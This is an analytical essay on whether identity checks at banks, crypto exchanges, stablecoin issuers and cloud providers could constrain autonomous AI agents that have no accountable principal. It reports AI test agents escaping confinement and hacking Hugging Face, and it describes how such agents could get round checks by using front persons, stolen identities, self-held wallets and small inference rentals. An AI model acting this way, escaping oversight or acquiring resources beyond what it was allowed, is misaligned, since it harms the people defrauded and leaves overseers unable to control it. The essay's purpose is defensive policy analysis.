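# Identity checks in banking, cloud computing, domain registration and hiring as limits on autonomous AI agents

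## What identity checks do, and why an AI agent falls outside them

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a supplier establishes who a customer is, both before serving them and for as long as the service lasts. Banks carry out the best-known checks. Cloud computing companies, domain registrars and employers have their own, some because the law requires it and some to keep out fraudsters. The checks are designed for a customer who is a person, or a company owned or run by people.

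AI agents do not fit that assumption. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), defines an AI agent as software in which a large language model works out the steps towards a goal set by humans and then carries them out by itself. Most agents act for a principal, a person or company that others can hold accountable for the agent. If an agent has no principal, no identifiable person or company directs it or answers for it. Such an agent would still have to obtain money, computers and other services. A service is a chokepoint if few suppliers provide it and they can refuse or withdraw it. Many chokepoints require an identity check before giving access. How far those checks could limit an agent without a principal is an open question.

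### The same fraud with and without a person behind it

Between January and August 2021, Charles O. Parks III obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud providers without paying for it, and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. He registered many accounts under various names, companies and email addresses, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme*. He told one provider that he was building a training company for 10,000 simultaneous students, but neither the company nor the students existed.

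The providers did react, but prosecutors alleged that Parks twice began using a new account within a day of the provider suspending the previous one for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity", as The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported. The ban alone therefore delayed him by about a day. He was stopped because the accounts, and the exchanges, payment provider and banks through which he moved the proceeds, could be traced to a man with an address. He was arrested in Nebraska on 13 April 2024, as the same office announced in *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December. A federal judge later sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes.

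If an AI agent without a principal did what Parks did, the provider could still suspend its account, and the agent could try again the next day, as he did. Investigators could follow the money, but the names on the accounts would belong to invented people or to real people who had no part in the plan, so the trail would not lead to a culprit the way it led to Parks in Omaha. A prosecutor would have no one to charge. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal analysis, concludes that under traditional doctrine an agent cannot bear criminal responsibility, because it lacks legal personhood, intent and capacity, and that it is unclear what punishment would mean for something without a body. Yet the agent's conduct could be the same as Parks's, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that agents, whatever their legal classification, can do things that would be crimes or civil wrongs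 if a human did them.

Forfeiture is the exception, because it would limit what the agent can do whether or not the agent minds the loss. If a court order can reach the agent's coins, the court can take them, leaving the agent with $500,000 less to spend on computers. For Parks, the same loss was a punishment.

### Exclusion, attribution and interruption

An identity check can do three things. Exclusion means that the supplier opens no account for a customer who cannot show an acceptable identity. Attribution means tracing an act to a person through the check's records. Interruption means cutting off a service already in use.

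Refusal, attribution and interruption all work whether or not the customer fears punishment. When a cloud company refuses an application, no server starts. Attribution relies on stored records of who opened an account and who paid for it, and is useful because other people can act on the name. Interruption happens when a supplier closes an account.

The functions still depend on one another, as the Parks case shows. Without dependable exclusion, interruption causes only a series of short outages. A supplier can close an account without knowing who holds it, but that doesn't stop the customer from returning under another name. To prevent that, the supplier needs an identity check good enough to link the two names.

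Deterrence theory expects people to weigh the likelihood of getting caught and the harshness of the penalty. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns on financial secrecy, argues in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) that neither consideration applies to an AI agent. Some legal scholars disagree. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that a competent agent, conscious or not, will refrain from an act if the legal sanction would, on balance, set back its goals. For this to work, courts must sanction the right agent, which is hard when software can copy itself, and the agent must hold property that a court can take. The paper proposes new legal mechanisms to meet both conditions. Until something of that kind exists, it is safer to assume, as Knobel does, that penalties will not deter an AI agent.

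Deterrence still applies to the humans and firms around the agent. A bank can lose its licence, and a front person (a human who lends a name, face, account or address to someone else, knowingly or not) can go to prison if they did so knowingly. Knobel's article in ACAMS Today relies on this deterrence in proposing that every company have at least one liable human, whose presence someone verifies at incorporation and at each change of ownership. It suggests giving the task of verification to licensed professionals because they "have something to lose".

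### Agents with a known, a hidden or no principal

How much a check achieves depends on who stands behind the agent, and here three situations need separating.

In the first case, the principal is known. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, and OpenAI itself announced the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In a complaint filed on 16 November, California alleges that about 700 agents were involved and that the attack lasted about two and a half days. The state is suing two OpenAI entities and up to 100 defendants not yet identified. It seeks injunctions, the surrender of profits and $2,500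 from each defendant for each proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It did not name any agent as a defendant, and did not need to, because the company behind the agents is known. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

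When the principal is known, attribution and interruption both work, because there is a company that can be sued and can switch the agents off. Exclusion is less certain even then. The agents got into Hugging Face with someone else's access, and a check on new customers doesn't stop an intruder who never applies for an account.

Knowing who an agent's principal is also may not settle who is liable. Anthropic, another AI developer, says in its registration statement for a stock market listing that it is unclear when an agent's actions bind the user or the company deploying it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite this passage as evidence of what they call a legal attribution gap. Arbel and colleagues note that a known principal may be abroad, bankrupt or dead. They also argue, by analogy, that if the law could reach only an employer, and never the employee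 who went on a killing spree, it would miss the party best placed to prevent the killing.

In the second situation the principal hides, as Parks did for a while. He later boasted on YouTube that he had spent ten days writing "a really nice crypto script", which he then ran at scale, so for much of 2021 the providers were dealing with automated software under names that did not lead directly to him. Anyone who deploys agents has some reason to hide too, since Arbel and colleagues observe that users and creators of AI will prefer, other things equal, that their agents' actions be hard to trace to them. They also estimate that starting a new instance of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or manufacturing a corporate one. The figure is rhetorical, but it illustrates how a check on names can help, by making an agent that is very easy to copy depend on an identity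 that is scarce.

Exclusion stops a hidden principal only if the supplier can spot the false or borrowed name. Attribution is partial, because it identifies the front person first and the principal later, if at all. Interruption works on every account the supplier finds. Deterrence can also work, because the principal can fear discovery.

In the third situation there is no principal. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an agent that goes on operating after its owner dies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, adds agents deployed specifically to persist on their own and service agents that escape confinement and copy themselves. Exclusion still works against such an agent, and may work better than against a hidden principal, because the agent has no human partner to join a video call or sign a form unless it recruits one. Attribution can identify front persons and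 careless suppliers, but there is no one directing the agent to identify. Interruption is therefore the main way to act on the agent once it is running, and it has to succeed against every copy that has its own funds.

To a supplier, an agent with a hidden principal looks the same as an agent with none, because in both cases the account holder does not answer. Investigators may spend months looking for a person who does not exist, and a principal who is found may claim to have lost control of the agent long before.

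### Why the agent cannot be the customer

The law recognises two kinds of person who can own things, sign contracts and appear in court. Natural persons are human beings. Legal persons, such as companies, are created by a registration that gives them an official name and address. Software is neither, and no registry accepts it. Knobel's article in ACAMS Today gives the example of the British form for setting up a company, which requires the name and address of each initial shareholder. An AI agent has no formal way to acquire either.

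The gap matters in practice as soon as an agent tries to buy something. On RentAHuman, a website where AI agents post tasks and pay people to do them, the contract has to belong to the developer, the account holder or the platform, because it can't belong to the agent. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, an Iranian lawyer who signed up as a worker asks which of the three a worker could sue over unpaid wages.

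An agent therefore never appears in a supplier's records as the customer. It either uses an account that its principal opened, uses one in another real person's name or an invented person's name, or buys where nobody asks for a name. Only the first is an ordinary commercial arrangement, and even then suppliers are unsure what they are dealing with. Technical credentials can prove that an agent exists and that someone authorised it to enter a system, but Blycha and colleagues stress that these credentials do not establish who is legally responsible for it. Some banks have responded by blocking outside agents from customer accounts altogether. The paper quotes a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, who explains that "there are no agreed standards yet for how a bank verifies an agent".

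Papers disagree on whether to change an agent's legal status. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* regards legal personhood for agents as impractical, because the penalties that make personhood useful would not work on them. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* argues that ownerless agents need some default status, because arrangements that rely on an owner or guardian fail when there is none. Arbel and colleagues propose a middle option, a corporation that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would have to own. These are still only proposals, and an agent currently has no legal name of its own to give on an application form.

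### What an agent needs, and two claims about it

An agent needs computers for as long as it runs, and it needs money unless it steals what it uses. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that fund themselves, lists the running costs as language model queries, computing, storage and transaction fees, plus a reserve for bad weeks. It also cites a report of an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned only about $200 in one week. That money came through platforms, which can ask whom they are paying.

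The agent also needs e-mail accounts, internet addresses and often a domain name so that others can reach it. These help it obtain the other things it needs. Parks, for example, applied to the cloud providers with e-mail addresses at his own companies' domains. Finally, some tasks require a person, such as visiting a building or showing a face to a camera. RentAHuman claims more than 776,000 registered workers, but according to JURIST it pays them over ordinary card and bank-transfer networks, so an agent that hires them still needs money that banks will move. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that an agent needs the skills to install and maintain copies of itself and to adapt to countermeasures. Identity checks do not restrict these skills, because no provider sells them.

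One reading of this list is that the agent can be stopped. Researchers usually treat an AI system's tendency to gather resources as a danger, but Arbel and colleagues treat its dependence on resources as a way to control it. They write, "An AI with no compute cannot even run." *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* offers some experimental support, reporting research in which models managed many of the tasks involved in copying themselves to rented machines but could not complete the whole process, "struggling in particular with identity verification". Those models date from before the middle of 2026, and the skill they lacked is improving quickly, so the result is weak evidence for a lasting conclusion.

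The opposing claim is that an agent can meet each need without passing an identity check. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points to a growing number of services that accept cryptocurrency for model access and cloud computing. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) classes access to cryptocurrency itself as a dangerous capability, partly because it is a step towards acquiring computing power. Newer payment methods may remove the point at which a supplier would normally ask for identification. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe x402, a protocol that lets software pay for each request as it makes it, without human approval or a billing relationship set up beforehand. It has early users but is not yet a standard. The need for rented machines may weaken as well. Blycha and colleagues, citing research that Anthropic published in October 2026, say that models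 may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, shutting down servers stops working as a safeguard once copying is reliable.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A supplier can accept cryptocurrency and still require a passport, so a list of services that accept cryptocurrency may include some that check identity.

The two claims also require different evidence. An agent has to meet all of its essential needs at once, but for each one it requires only one supplier who will serve it or one victim to steal from. Defenders can stop the agent by closing off a single essential need, provided they do so everywhere. If one cloud company accepts the agent, it can get computing even when all the others refuse, but this does not help it get money. Sometimes a need can be met only at a higher price or for a week at a time. The agent's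 survival then depends on whether it earns enough and moves quickly enough to keep ahead of the next suspension. The needs also differ in urgency. An agent that loses all its computers stops at once, whereas one that cannot find a courier may be able to wait.

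## Bank accounts and payments

Banking has the strictest identity checks of any service an agent needs. In most countries, banks must verify a customer's identity before opening an account and monitor the account afterwards. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the standards and governments write them into national law, so banks in different countries ask broadly similar questions.

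### Opening an account

An American bank must first collect at least a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, usually a taxpayer number. A company gives its name, place of business and tax number. An agent has none of these, so it would have to enter the details of a real person, a company or someone it had made up.

Next the bank verifies the details by inspecting a passport or driving licence, comparing the application with credit files and other records, or both. Customers who apply on a phone often photograph the document and then film their own face, and software checks that the face is live and matches the picture. US rules require the bank to form a reasonable belief that it knows the customer's true identity but let it choose how, so the face check is not mandatory. An agent would need a document and, at many banks, a matching face, so it would have to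 find a human to supply them or forge them.

If the customer is a company, the bank also looks for the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. A US bank has to identify each individual who owns 25% or more of the company, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it. A company may have no owner with a stake that large, but it must always name someone in charge, and an AI agent cannot fill that role. The check is weak because the bank must confirm that the named person exists but may generally accept the applicant's word that this person owns or runs the company, unless it has reason to doubt this. Since March 2025, American companies no longer have to report their owners to the Treasury, so the bank has less information to check the applicant's claim against.

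### Keeping the account open

Once the account is open, the bank's software flags payments that do not fit what the bank would expect from such a customer. Staff then decide whether to ask questions. If they do, the agent would have to explain, for example, where a deposit came from or what an invoice was for.

Monitoring systems may have trouble with agents of any kind. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund note, says that traditional fraud models rely on human patterns of behaviour and become ineffective when autonomous agents start the transactions. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports a similar complaint from panellists at a banking conference, who said that banks built their defences for humans and that agents now use a customer's own credentials. An account that behaves like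 a machine may still attract attention, but this will become less likely as more ordinary customers let software do their banking.

A bank that suspects a crime reports it to the authorities. In the United States, it generally has 30 days from detection to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, and it may not tell the customer. The report helps investigators trace who was responsible, but if an AI agent were acting on no one's behalf, it would lead at best to a front person. Software can also empty an account well before the filing deadline.

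A bank can restrict or close an account under its contract with the customer. It must also freeze an account when a court order or seizure warrant requires it, and block the property of anyone on a sanctions list.

Sanctions work less well against software that nobody owns. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that obscure where coins came from. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, that the Treasury had no power to block the Tornado Cash programs that nobody could change or control, because they were not property. An agent's money is different because a bank or a court can take control of it. US prosecutors can also bring a civil forfeiture case against the money itself, so they could take an agent's balance even if it had no owner.

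### Agents that use a customer's password

Banks today worry mostly about agents that enter existing accounts rather than apply for new ones. In *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) wrote on 22 October that major US banks were detecting outside agents inside customer accounts. Most of her sources were unnamed. Typically the customer had given the agent a password and permission to use it, although most banks require humans to log in themselves. In other cases, agents rang call centres or took actions that did not appear to follow from the user's instructions.

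The episode was less alarming than some headlines. Mills said the agents were largely doing what their users wanted, and gave the example of one that called a bank with a complaint without consulting the account holder, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. David Sacks, whom CBS describes as the White House AI czar, replied that such agents might break a bank's terms but were "in no way cyberattacks". A banking source told Reuters that a bank cannot automatically call access unauthorised if the account holder shared the login voluntarily, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Neither the Axios nor the Reuters report confirmed that any customer had lost money.

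Banks' limited ability to tell who is behind an agent matters more for an agent without a principal. One executive told Mills that the bank struggles to tell agents apart, and to tell whether a user authorised an agent or the agent got in on its own. This is because an agent that logs in with a customer's password has all of the customer's permissions and leaves no separate audit trail, as National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) explains. The banking source quoted by Reuters was more confident, saying that banks typically spot and block transactions by such agents. Both accounts may be right, because a bank can recognise automated activity without knowing who, if anyone, authorised it.

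Banks have responded by restricting access and changing who bears the loss. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes those two banks' policies, and Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announces new terms for customers.

| Institution | Position on outside agents, October to November 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks them from its platforms; says it has not seen rogue agents there | Mills |
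| JPMorgan Chase | Does not let third parties log in with a customer's credentials; from 1 January 2027, treats the instructions of an agent the customer let in as the customer's own | National Law Review |
| Citi | Does not let them log in or transact; allows limited read-only access through certain data-sharing providers | Albu |
| Bank of America | Limits their access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable; wants a human to approve money leaving an account | Albu |
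| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents; is developing connections that let agents read information but not move money | National Law Review |
| Wells Fargo | No outright block; from 24 November 2026, may treat an agent's requests as the customer's own, and may block particular tools | Wells Fargo |

Schwab's chief executive said that unauthorised agents try to move client money 10 to 20 times a week, according to National Law Review. This is the firm's own count and includes only the attempts it caught.

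Most banks allow or plan to allow read-only access, which lets an agent see a balance but not spend it. This is enough for budgeting but not for paying a server bill. The stricter restrictions may not last, because security is only part of banks' motive for them. Agents could move household savings from current accounts paying about 0.1% into alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%, and National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. American regulators are reconsidering a rule on customers' rights to share their financial data, including whether banks may charge for access. If banks can charge, they will have a reason to admit agents through their own channel, with permissions and limits for each agent.

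New terms at Citi, PNC and Citizens make customers responsible for what their agents do, even if the agent makes a mistake or someone hacks it, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. The bank can then hold a person responsible, whatever the agent was doing. The terms are hard to apply when an agent has stolen the customer's password, because the customer never gave it access.

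Even when the customer consents to an AI agent making payments, the law is not entirely clear. Under US rules on electronic transfers, consumers generally bear the loss if they gave another person access to their account and did not tell the bank to revoke it. That rule may not cover AI agents, because software is not a person. According to National Law Review, regulators have indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

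### Who gave the order

Davidovic and Tourpe describe the same difficulty as a question of authorisation. Most payment regimes require that a bank can trace each order to an instruction from the account holder or someone legally recognised as acting for them. When a user tells an AI agent to buy a certain kind of book at the best price once one comes out, the user gives only a general mandate. The software chooses the seller, the time and the amount, so there is no instruction from the user for the individual payment.

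The proposal divides a payment into three layers. In the first, the AI agent interprets what the user wants and prepares a payment. In the second, fixed rules check that payment against the user's mandate, the spending limits, the sanctions lists and the bank's other controls. The third settles payments that pass, without reinterpreting them. The layers are separate because a language model can give different answers to the same request, while a payment system must treat identical orders identically and often cannot reverse them. The scheme is presented as a design principle, not as a description of how all existing systems work.

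Applied strictly, the second layer would stop an agent without a principal, because nobody could have given it a mandate. In practice, the rules can only establish whether the mandate is valid. A front person can issue a valid mandate. So can an owner who later dies, and the agent could keep spending until the mandate expired or someone revoked it. Short expiry dates would limit spending after an owner's death, but all customers would have to renew their mandates more often.

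Human approval would be a tougher obstacle. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend it for high-risk or high-value payments, and Bank of America's position goes further. An agent that recruited a human to open an account would need that human again for each payment above the threshold. Frequent approvals would slow payments, however, and according to the note, delays could create shortages of cash elsewhere in a payment system. Payments below the threshold would also need no approval, and these might well include the bills for a modest amount of computing.

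Because settled payments are hard to undo, the paper also calls for kill switches that can interrupt an agent before settlement. Stock exchanges and brokers already use them for automated trading, where they depend on regulated intermediaries, central control and someone clearly accountable. According to the paper, agents that work across several platforms may weaken all of these conditions. A badly designed switch could also become a single point of failure, or let an attacker shut down legitimate payments. The paper therefore favours several switches at different points in the payment chain, with graduated responses. These could work on an agent with no principal, provided its money passes through a firm that has a switch.

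### Paying without a bank

An AI agent can set up a cryptocurrency wallet without applying for an account. A self-held wallet is a pair of cryptographic keys: a private key that signs payments, and a public key from which others derive the address to pay. Ordinary software can generate both in a moment, without a provider that could ask for a name or refuse service. Once the agent has coins at that address, it can send them to anyone willing to take them.

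Davidovic and Tourpe describe standards for programmable wallets that enforce spending limits, bar certain recipients or require approval before a payment goes out. These restrictions are useful to an owner who wants to tightly control an agent's spending. An unsupervised agent could create another wallet without them and receive its later income there.

The identity checks are therefore done by the businesses that wallet holders deal with, most importantly exchanges, which swap coins for bank money. The FATF extended its standards to exchanges in 2019, and in the United States and the European Union they have to identify their customers much as banks do. For transfers above €1,000 between a customer's account and a self-held wallet, EU rules also require the exchange to check whether the customer controls the wallet. An agent would have to pass such checks to exchange dollars it had earned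 for coins, or coins for dollars. If it both earned and spent coins, it might never use an exchange.

Merchants can also carry out checks. A shop that takes cryptocurrency for its own goods usually has no general duty to identify the buyer, although the company that processes the payment may screen the address against lists of known criminal wallets. A new wallet has no history to screen until it receives coins, but most blockchains record every transfer publicly, so the processor can then trace where the coins came from. This makes an agent funded by stolen money easier to recognise than one funded by honest sales.

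### What stablecoin issuers can freeze

Bitcoin has no issuer, and no company can freeze it in a self-held wallet. Companies can freeze the two largest dollar stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar. Tether, which issues USDT, and Circle, which issues USDC, can each block an address in the program that runs their token. Tokens at a blocked address stay visible on the blockchain but can't move. The issuer doesn't need to know who holds the key, so it can freeze the tokens of an agent without a principal just as it can freeze a thief's.

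The issuers differ widely in how much they freeze. According to AMLBot, a compliance software vendor, Tether froze about $3.3 billion across more than 7,000 addresses between 2023 and 2025, while Circle froze about $109 million across fewer than 400. Anyone can check the vendor's figures against the public blockchain. Much of the gap probably reflects policy, since Tether often acts on requests from investigators, while Circle has generally waited until it was legally required to act.

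The speed of freezes also varies. AMLBot found in May 2025 that Tether's internal approval process left a delay between the start of a freeze and its effect, 44 minutes in one example. It also found that holders had moved about $78 million out of reach during such delays since 2017, a small amount compared with the total frozen. The investigation before a freeze can take far longer. Tether said its November 2023 freeze of about $225 million linked to investment scams followed a months-long investigation. An agent that keeps a small balance and spends it quickly may have little left to freeze by the time an investigation ends.

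The US GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025, will require stablecoin issuers to be technically able to block, freeze or destroy tokens when they receive a lawful order. The order must specify the tokens or accounts but need not name their owner. The Act, which takes effect by January 2027 at the latest, also brings issuers under the same anti-money-laundering statute as banks. Its customer checks apply to people who hold an account with the issuer, typically to buy or redeem tokens directly, but not to people who only receive tokens from another wallet. An agent paid in stablecoins could therefore hold them without identifying itself to the issuer, though the issuer could still be ordered to freeze them.

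The European Union is tightening the checks at crypto exchanges and similar firms. From 10 July 2027, its anti-money-laundering regulation will forbid them to keep anonymous crypto accounts or accounts that allow extra concealment through coins designed for anonymity. They will have to carry out full customer checks on one-off transactions of €1,000 or more and identify the customer for smaller ones. The regulation does not ban self-held wallets, and the prohibition does not cover companies that supply wallet software but have no control over the coins.

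Criminals still use stablecoins even though issuers can freeze them. Chainalysis, which sells blockchain tracing services, estimated that stablecoins made up 84% of the value of the illicit cryptocurrency transactions it identified in 2025. Presumably most criminals think a steady price and wide acceptance are worth the risk. An agent with bills in dollars would have the same reasons to hold stablecoins, and issuers could freeze its holdings too.

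### How much criminal money the checks catch

Banks have applied identity checks to human criminals for decades, but the results look poor by the usual measure, the share of criminal proceeds that authorities seize or confiscate. In *Does crime still pay?* (2016), Europol, the EU's police agency, compared national authorities' figures for 2010 to 2014 with an estimate that illicit markets in the EU brought in about €110 billion a year. Authorities provisionally seized or froze about €2.4 billion a year, or 2.2% of the estimated proceeds, and finally confiscated 1.1%. Europol's 2023 assessment of financial crime put annual seizures at at least €4.1 billion in 2020 and 2021, still below 2% of estimated proceeds.

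Worldwide estimates are lower and less precise. In *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011), the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime drew on earlier studies to estimate that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and that authorities seized and froze less than 1% of the laundered money that passed through the financial system, probably around 0.2%. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering* (2020), used published estimates of this kind to argue that anti-money laundering policy has an impact of less than 0.1% on criminal finances, and that compliance costs are more than a hundred times the amount recovered.

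All of these percentages divide an amount that authorities partly know by total criminal proceeds, which nobody can observe. Estimates of those proceeds rest on assumptions about drug prices, consumption and unreported fraud, and UNODC's own range ran from 2.3% to 5.5% of world output. The denominator also includes money that criminals have already spent, such as a drug dealer's payments for supplies and wages, which a court may never be able to recover. As a percentage of the profits still in criminal hands, the share would be higher, but very likely still low.

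Even an exact confiscation rate would not measure deterrence. Suppose that criminals would make €200 billion a year without banks' checks, but make only €100 billion because of them. If the authorities confiscate €1 billion, the rate is 1%, although the checks have halved the proceeds. The rate would also be 1% if the checks had deterred nobody and criminals had made the same €100 billion. Pol's figure of less than 0.1% counts only recovered money as impact, so it leaves out refused applications and any crime that the checks prevented or made less profitable. The low rates are evidence only that the authorities seldom confiscate criminal money once it is in the financial system.

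Some of what the rates omit, notably the fear of discovery that may keep a human from laundering money, would not apply to an agent without a principal. Refusals and higher costs would still matter, perhaps more than they do to a drug trafficker, who can pay a launderer's commission out of a large margin. The agent mentioned earlier that earned about $200 in a week could not pay much, though an agent that stole its money could pay more.

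Confiscation is also slower than a refused payment. It usually follows years of investigation and litigation, and a human who wants to keep a house or a pension has to worry about it throughout. In Parks's case, almost three years passed between the fraud and the arrest. An agent that spends its income on computing within days would have nothing left for a court to take after three years, but a refused payment in the week its server bill was due could shut it down.

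## Renting computing power

An agent with money still needs computers to run on, and who can cut it off depends on where its language model runs. An agent has two parts, which can be on different computers. The model produces the agent's next steps, and a much smaller program keeps the agent's notes, sends requests to the model and carries out those steps. The program can run on a cheap ordinary server, but a large model needs several specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs).

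### Hosted models and rented machines

Many agents use a hosted model, which the developer keeps on machines it controls and customers pay to use through an account. If the developer closes the account, the agent can no longer use the model to work out its next step. The developer can often inspect the requests too, so it may notice that an agent is committing fraud even if the name on the account is false. However, the agent's program and notes remain on the separate server that runs the program, and the agent could continue if it had a second account, perhaps a stolen one, or access to a rival developer's model.

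Developers lose this control once somebody else has the model's parameters. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and an agent or a thief might copy a model that its developer meant to keep private. The developer can't stop such a copy by closing an account. The agent still needs a machine powerful enough to run the copy. Unless it steals computing power or finds someone to buy and house the hardware, it has to rent from a cloud provider, which can block it by refusing service.

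Some companies host open-weight models and sell access to them, much as developers sell access to their own models. These companies can also close accounts, but several may offer the same model, so an agent that loses access through one company can keep using the model through another.

A company that only rents out machines knows less about its customers' activities than one that hosts the model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) explains that a cloud provider knows which chips a customer uses and for how many hours, because it bills for them. Its privacy commitments keep it from looking at what the customer runs, and some providers sell "confidential" computing that makes this technically impossible. An agent renting eight GPUs around the clock would therefore look much like a start-up running a chatbot. The provider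 can switch the machine off at any moment, but it would normally have no reason to do so without a complaint, a missed payment or a failed identity check.

### A check on the largest customers

When Egan and Heim wrote, American cloud providers did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require these checks, under rules modelled on those for banks. The requirement would apply mainly to cloud companies, but they left open whether it should also cover hardware suppliers and large technology firms that train models on their own chips.

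The duty would begin only when a customer's use approached a threshold. Egan and Heim measure use as the total number of arithmetic operations, which a provider can work out from the hours it bills. They suggest an initial threshold of about the number used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and cite an estimate that this training cost $50 million. Providers would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached it without completing the identity check would lose access. The government would revise the threshold regularly, partly because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

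Above the threshold, a company would have to supply proof of incorporation, its registered office address, its tax number and a list of its directors. It would also name its key staff and every beneficial owner, with their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. The provider would check these details against official registries, ask what the computing power was for and, where relevant, investigate anyone the customer was renting it out to. It would then watch for changes, such as a pattern of use that didn't match the work the customer had described. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, which might include being on a sanctions list, having strong links to a country of concern or having an unclear source of funding.

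An agent without a principal would find this check as hard to pass as a bank's checks on a company. A false account of the purpose might still succeed because, as Egan and Heim concede, providers would struggle to verify what customers told them. Parks's imaginary training company is an example of such an account.

A larger problem is that the agent would almost certainly never face the check. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of operations over weeks or months, while running a finished model (inference) takes far fewer per answer. Egan and Heim explicitly leave inference out of their proposal. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform at most about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, or 2.5 × 10²³ in a year. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At full speed, the server would need about 80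 years to perform that many operations and reach the threshold.

In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself, and they recommend measures to ensure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. That recommendation makes sense only if the check also applies to small customers, because such a worm would run copies of a finished model and would not need to train one.

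Egan and Heim had good reasons for concentrating on customers who rent large amounts of computing power. A high threshold affects few customers and few providers, most of them rich enough to bear the cost. Orders for thousands of GPUs usually involve advance requests and negotiations with a sales team, so the provider already knows something about the buyer. Egan and Heim also expect most customers to use far less than the threshold and a few to use far more, which would leave little doubt about whom to check.

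Even large customers could try to avoid the scheme by splitting a project among several accounts or providers. Egan and Heim want providers to exchange information to detect this, possibly through a cryptographic method that lets two companies identify shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. American competition law may restrict such exchanges, so Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance. They also hoped that the federal register of beneficial owners, which was due to open in January 2024, would help with shell companies, but American companies no longer have to report to it.

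The duty would also need enforcement. Egan and Heim write that American banks widely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. A cloud company is similarly tempted to ask few questions, because it loses revenue whenever it refuses a customer. Egan and Heim therefore recommend substantial fines for deliberate violations and rewards for employees who report them.

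### The American proposal to identify cloud customers

Egan and Heim suggested combining their scheme with light checks on all cloud customers, which President Trump had already ordered in January 2021. To stop foreign hackers from using American servers, he directed the Commerce Department by executive order to make American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented processing, storage and networks) verify the identity of foreign customers. The department published a proposed rule on 29 January 2024.

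The proposed identity check applied to accounts of any size, including free trials. Providers would have to find out whether each customer was foreign and, if so, collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and IP addresses. They would then have to verify the customer's identity, using methods they chose according to the risk. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to do the same. Providers with an approved programme for preventing abuse could apply for an exemption. A separate provision would require providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity.

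This would be more relevant to an agent that wants to rent one server than a threshold set for GPT-4. However, if the agent used an American's identity, the provider would only have to check whether it was foreign, and the rule would impose no duty on providers that operate only in another country's market. The rule would help most when an agent used invented details that nobody had checked before.

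Cloud companies and their trade associations objected that the proposal was too broad and expensive, and that collecting so much personal information would create privacy risks. They also warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers, while serious criminals would keep using stolen identities. Banks' experience partly supports the complaint about cost. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, although that covers much more than identity checks. They share the concern about customers leaving, so they want other countries to adopt matching rules.

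An identity check adds a requirement for someone who would otherwise need only an email address and a payment method to rent computing power, though it may hardly hinder a criminal who already has a supply of stolen identities.

The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without finalizing the rule. Trump then revoked a later Biden order that the reports about AI training depended on, but he kept his own 2021 order, which is the legal basis for the identity checks. As of December 2026, the rule still appears to be only a proposal.

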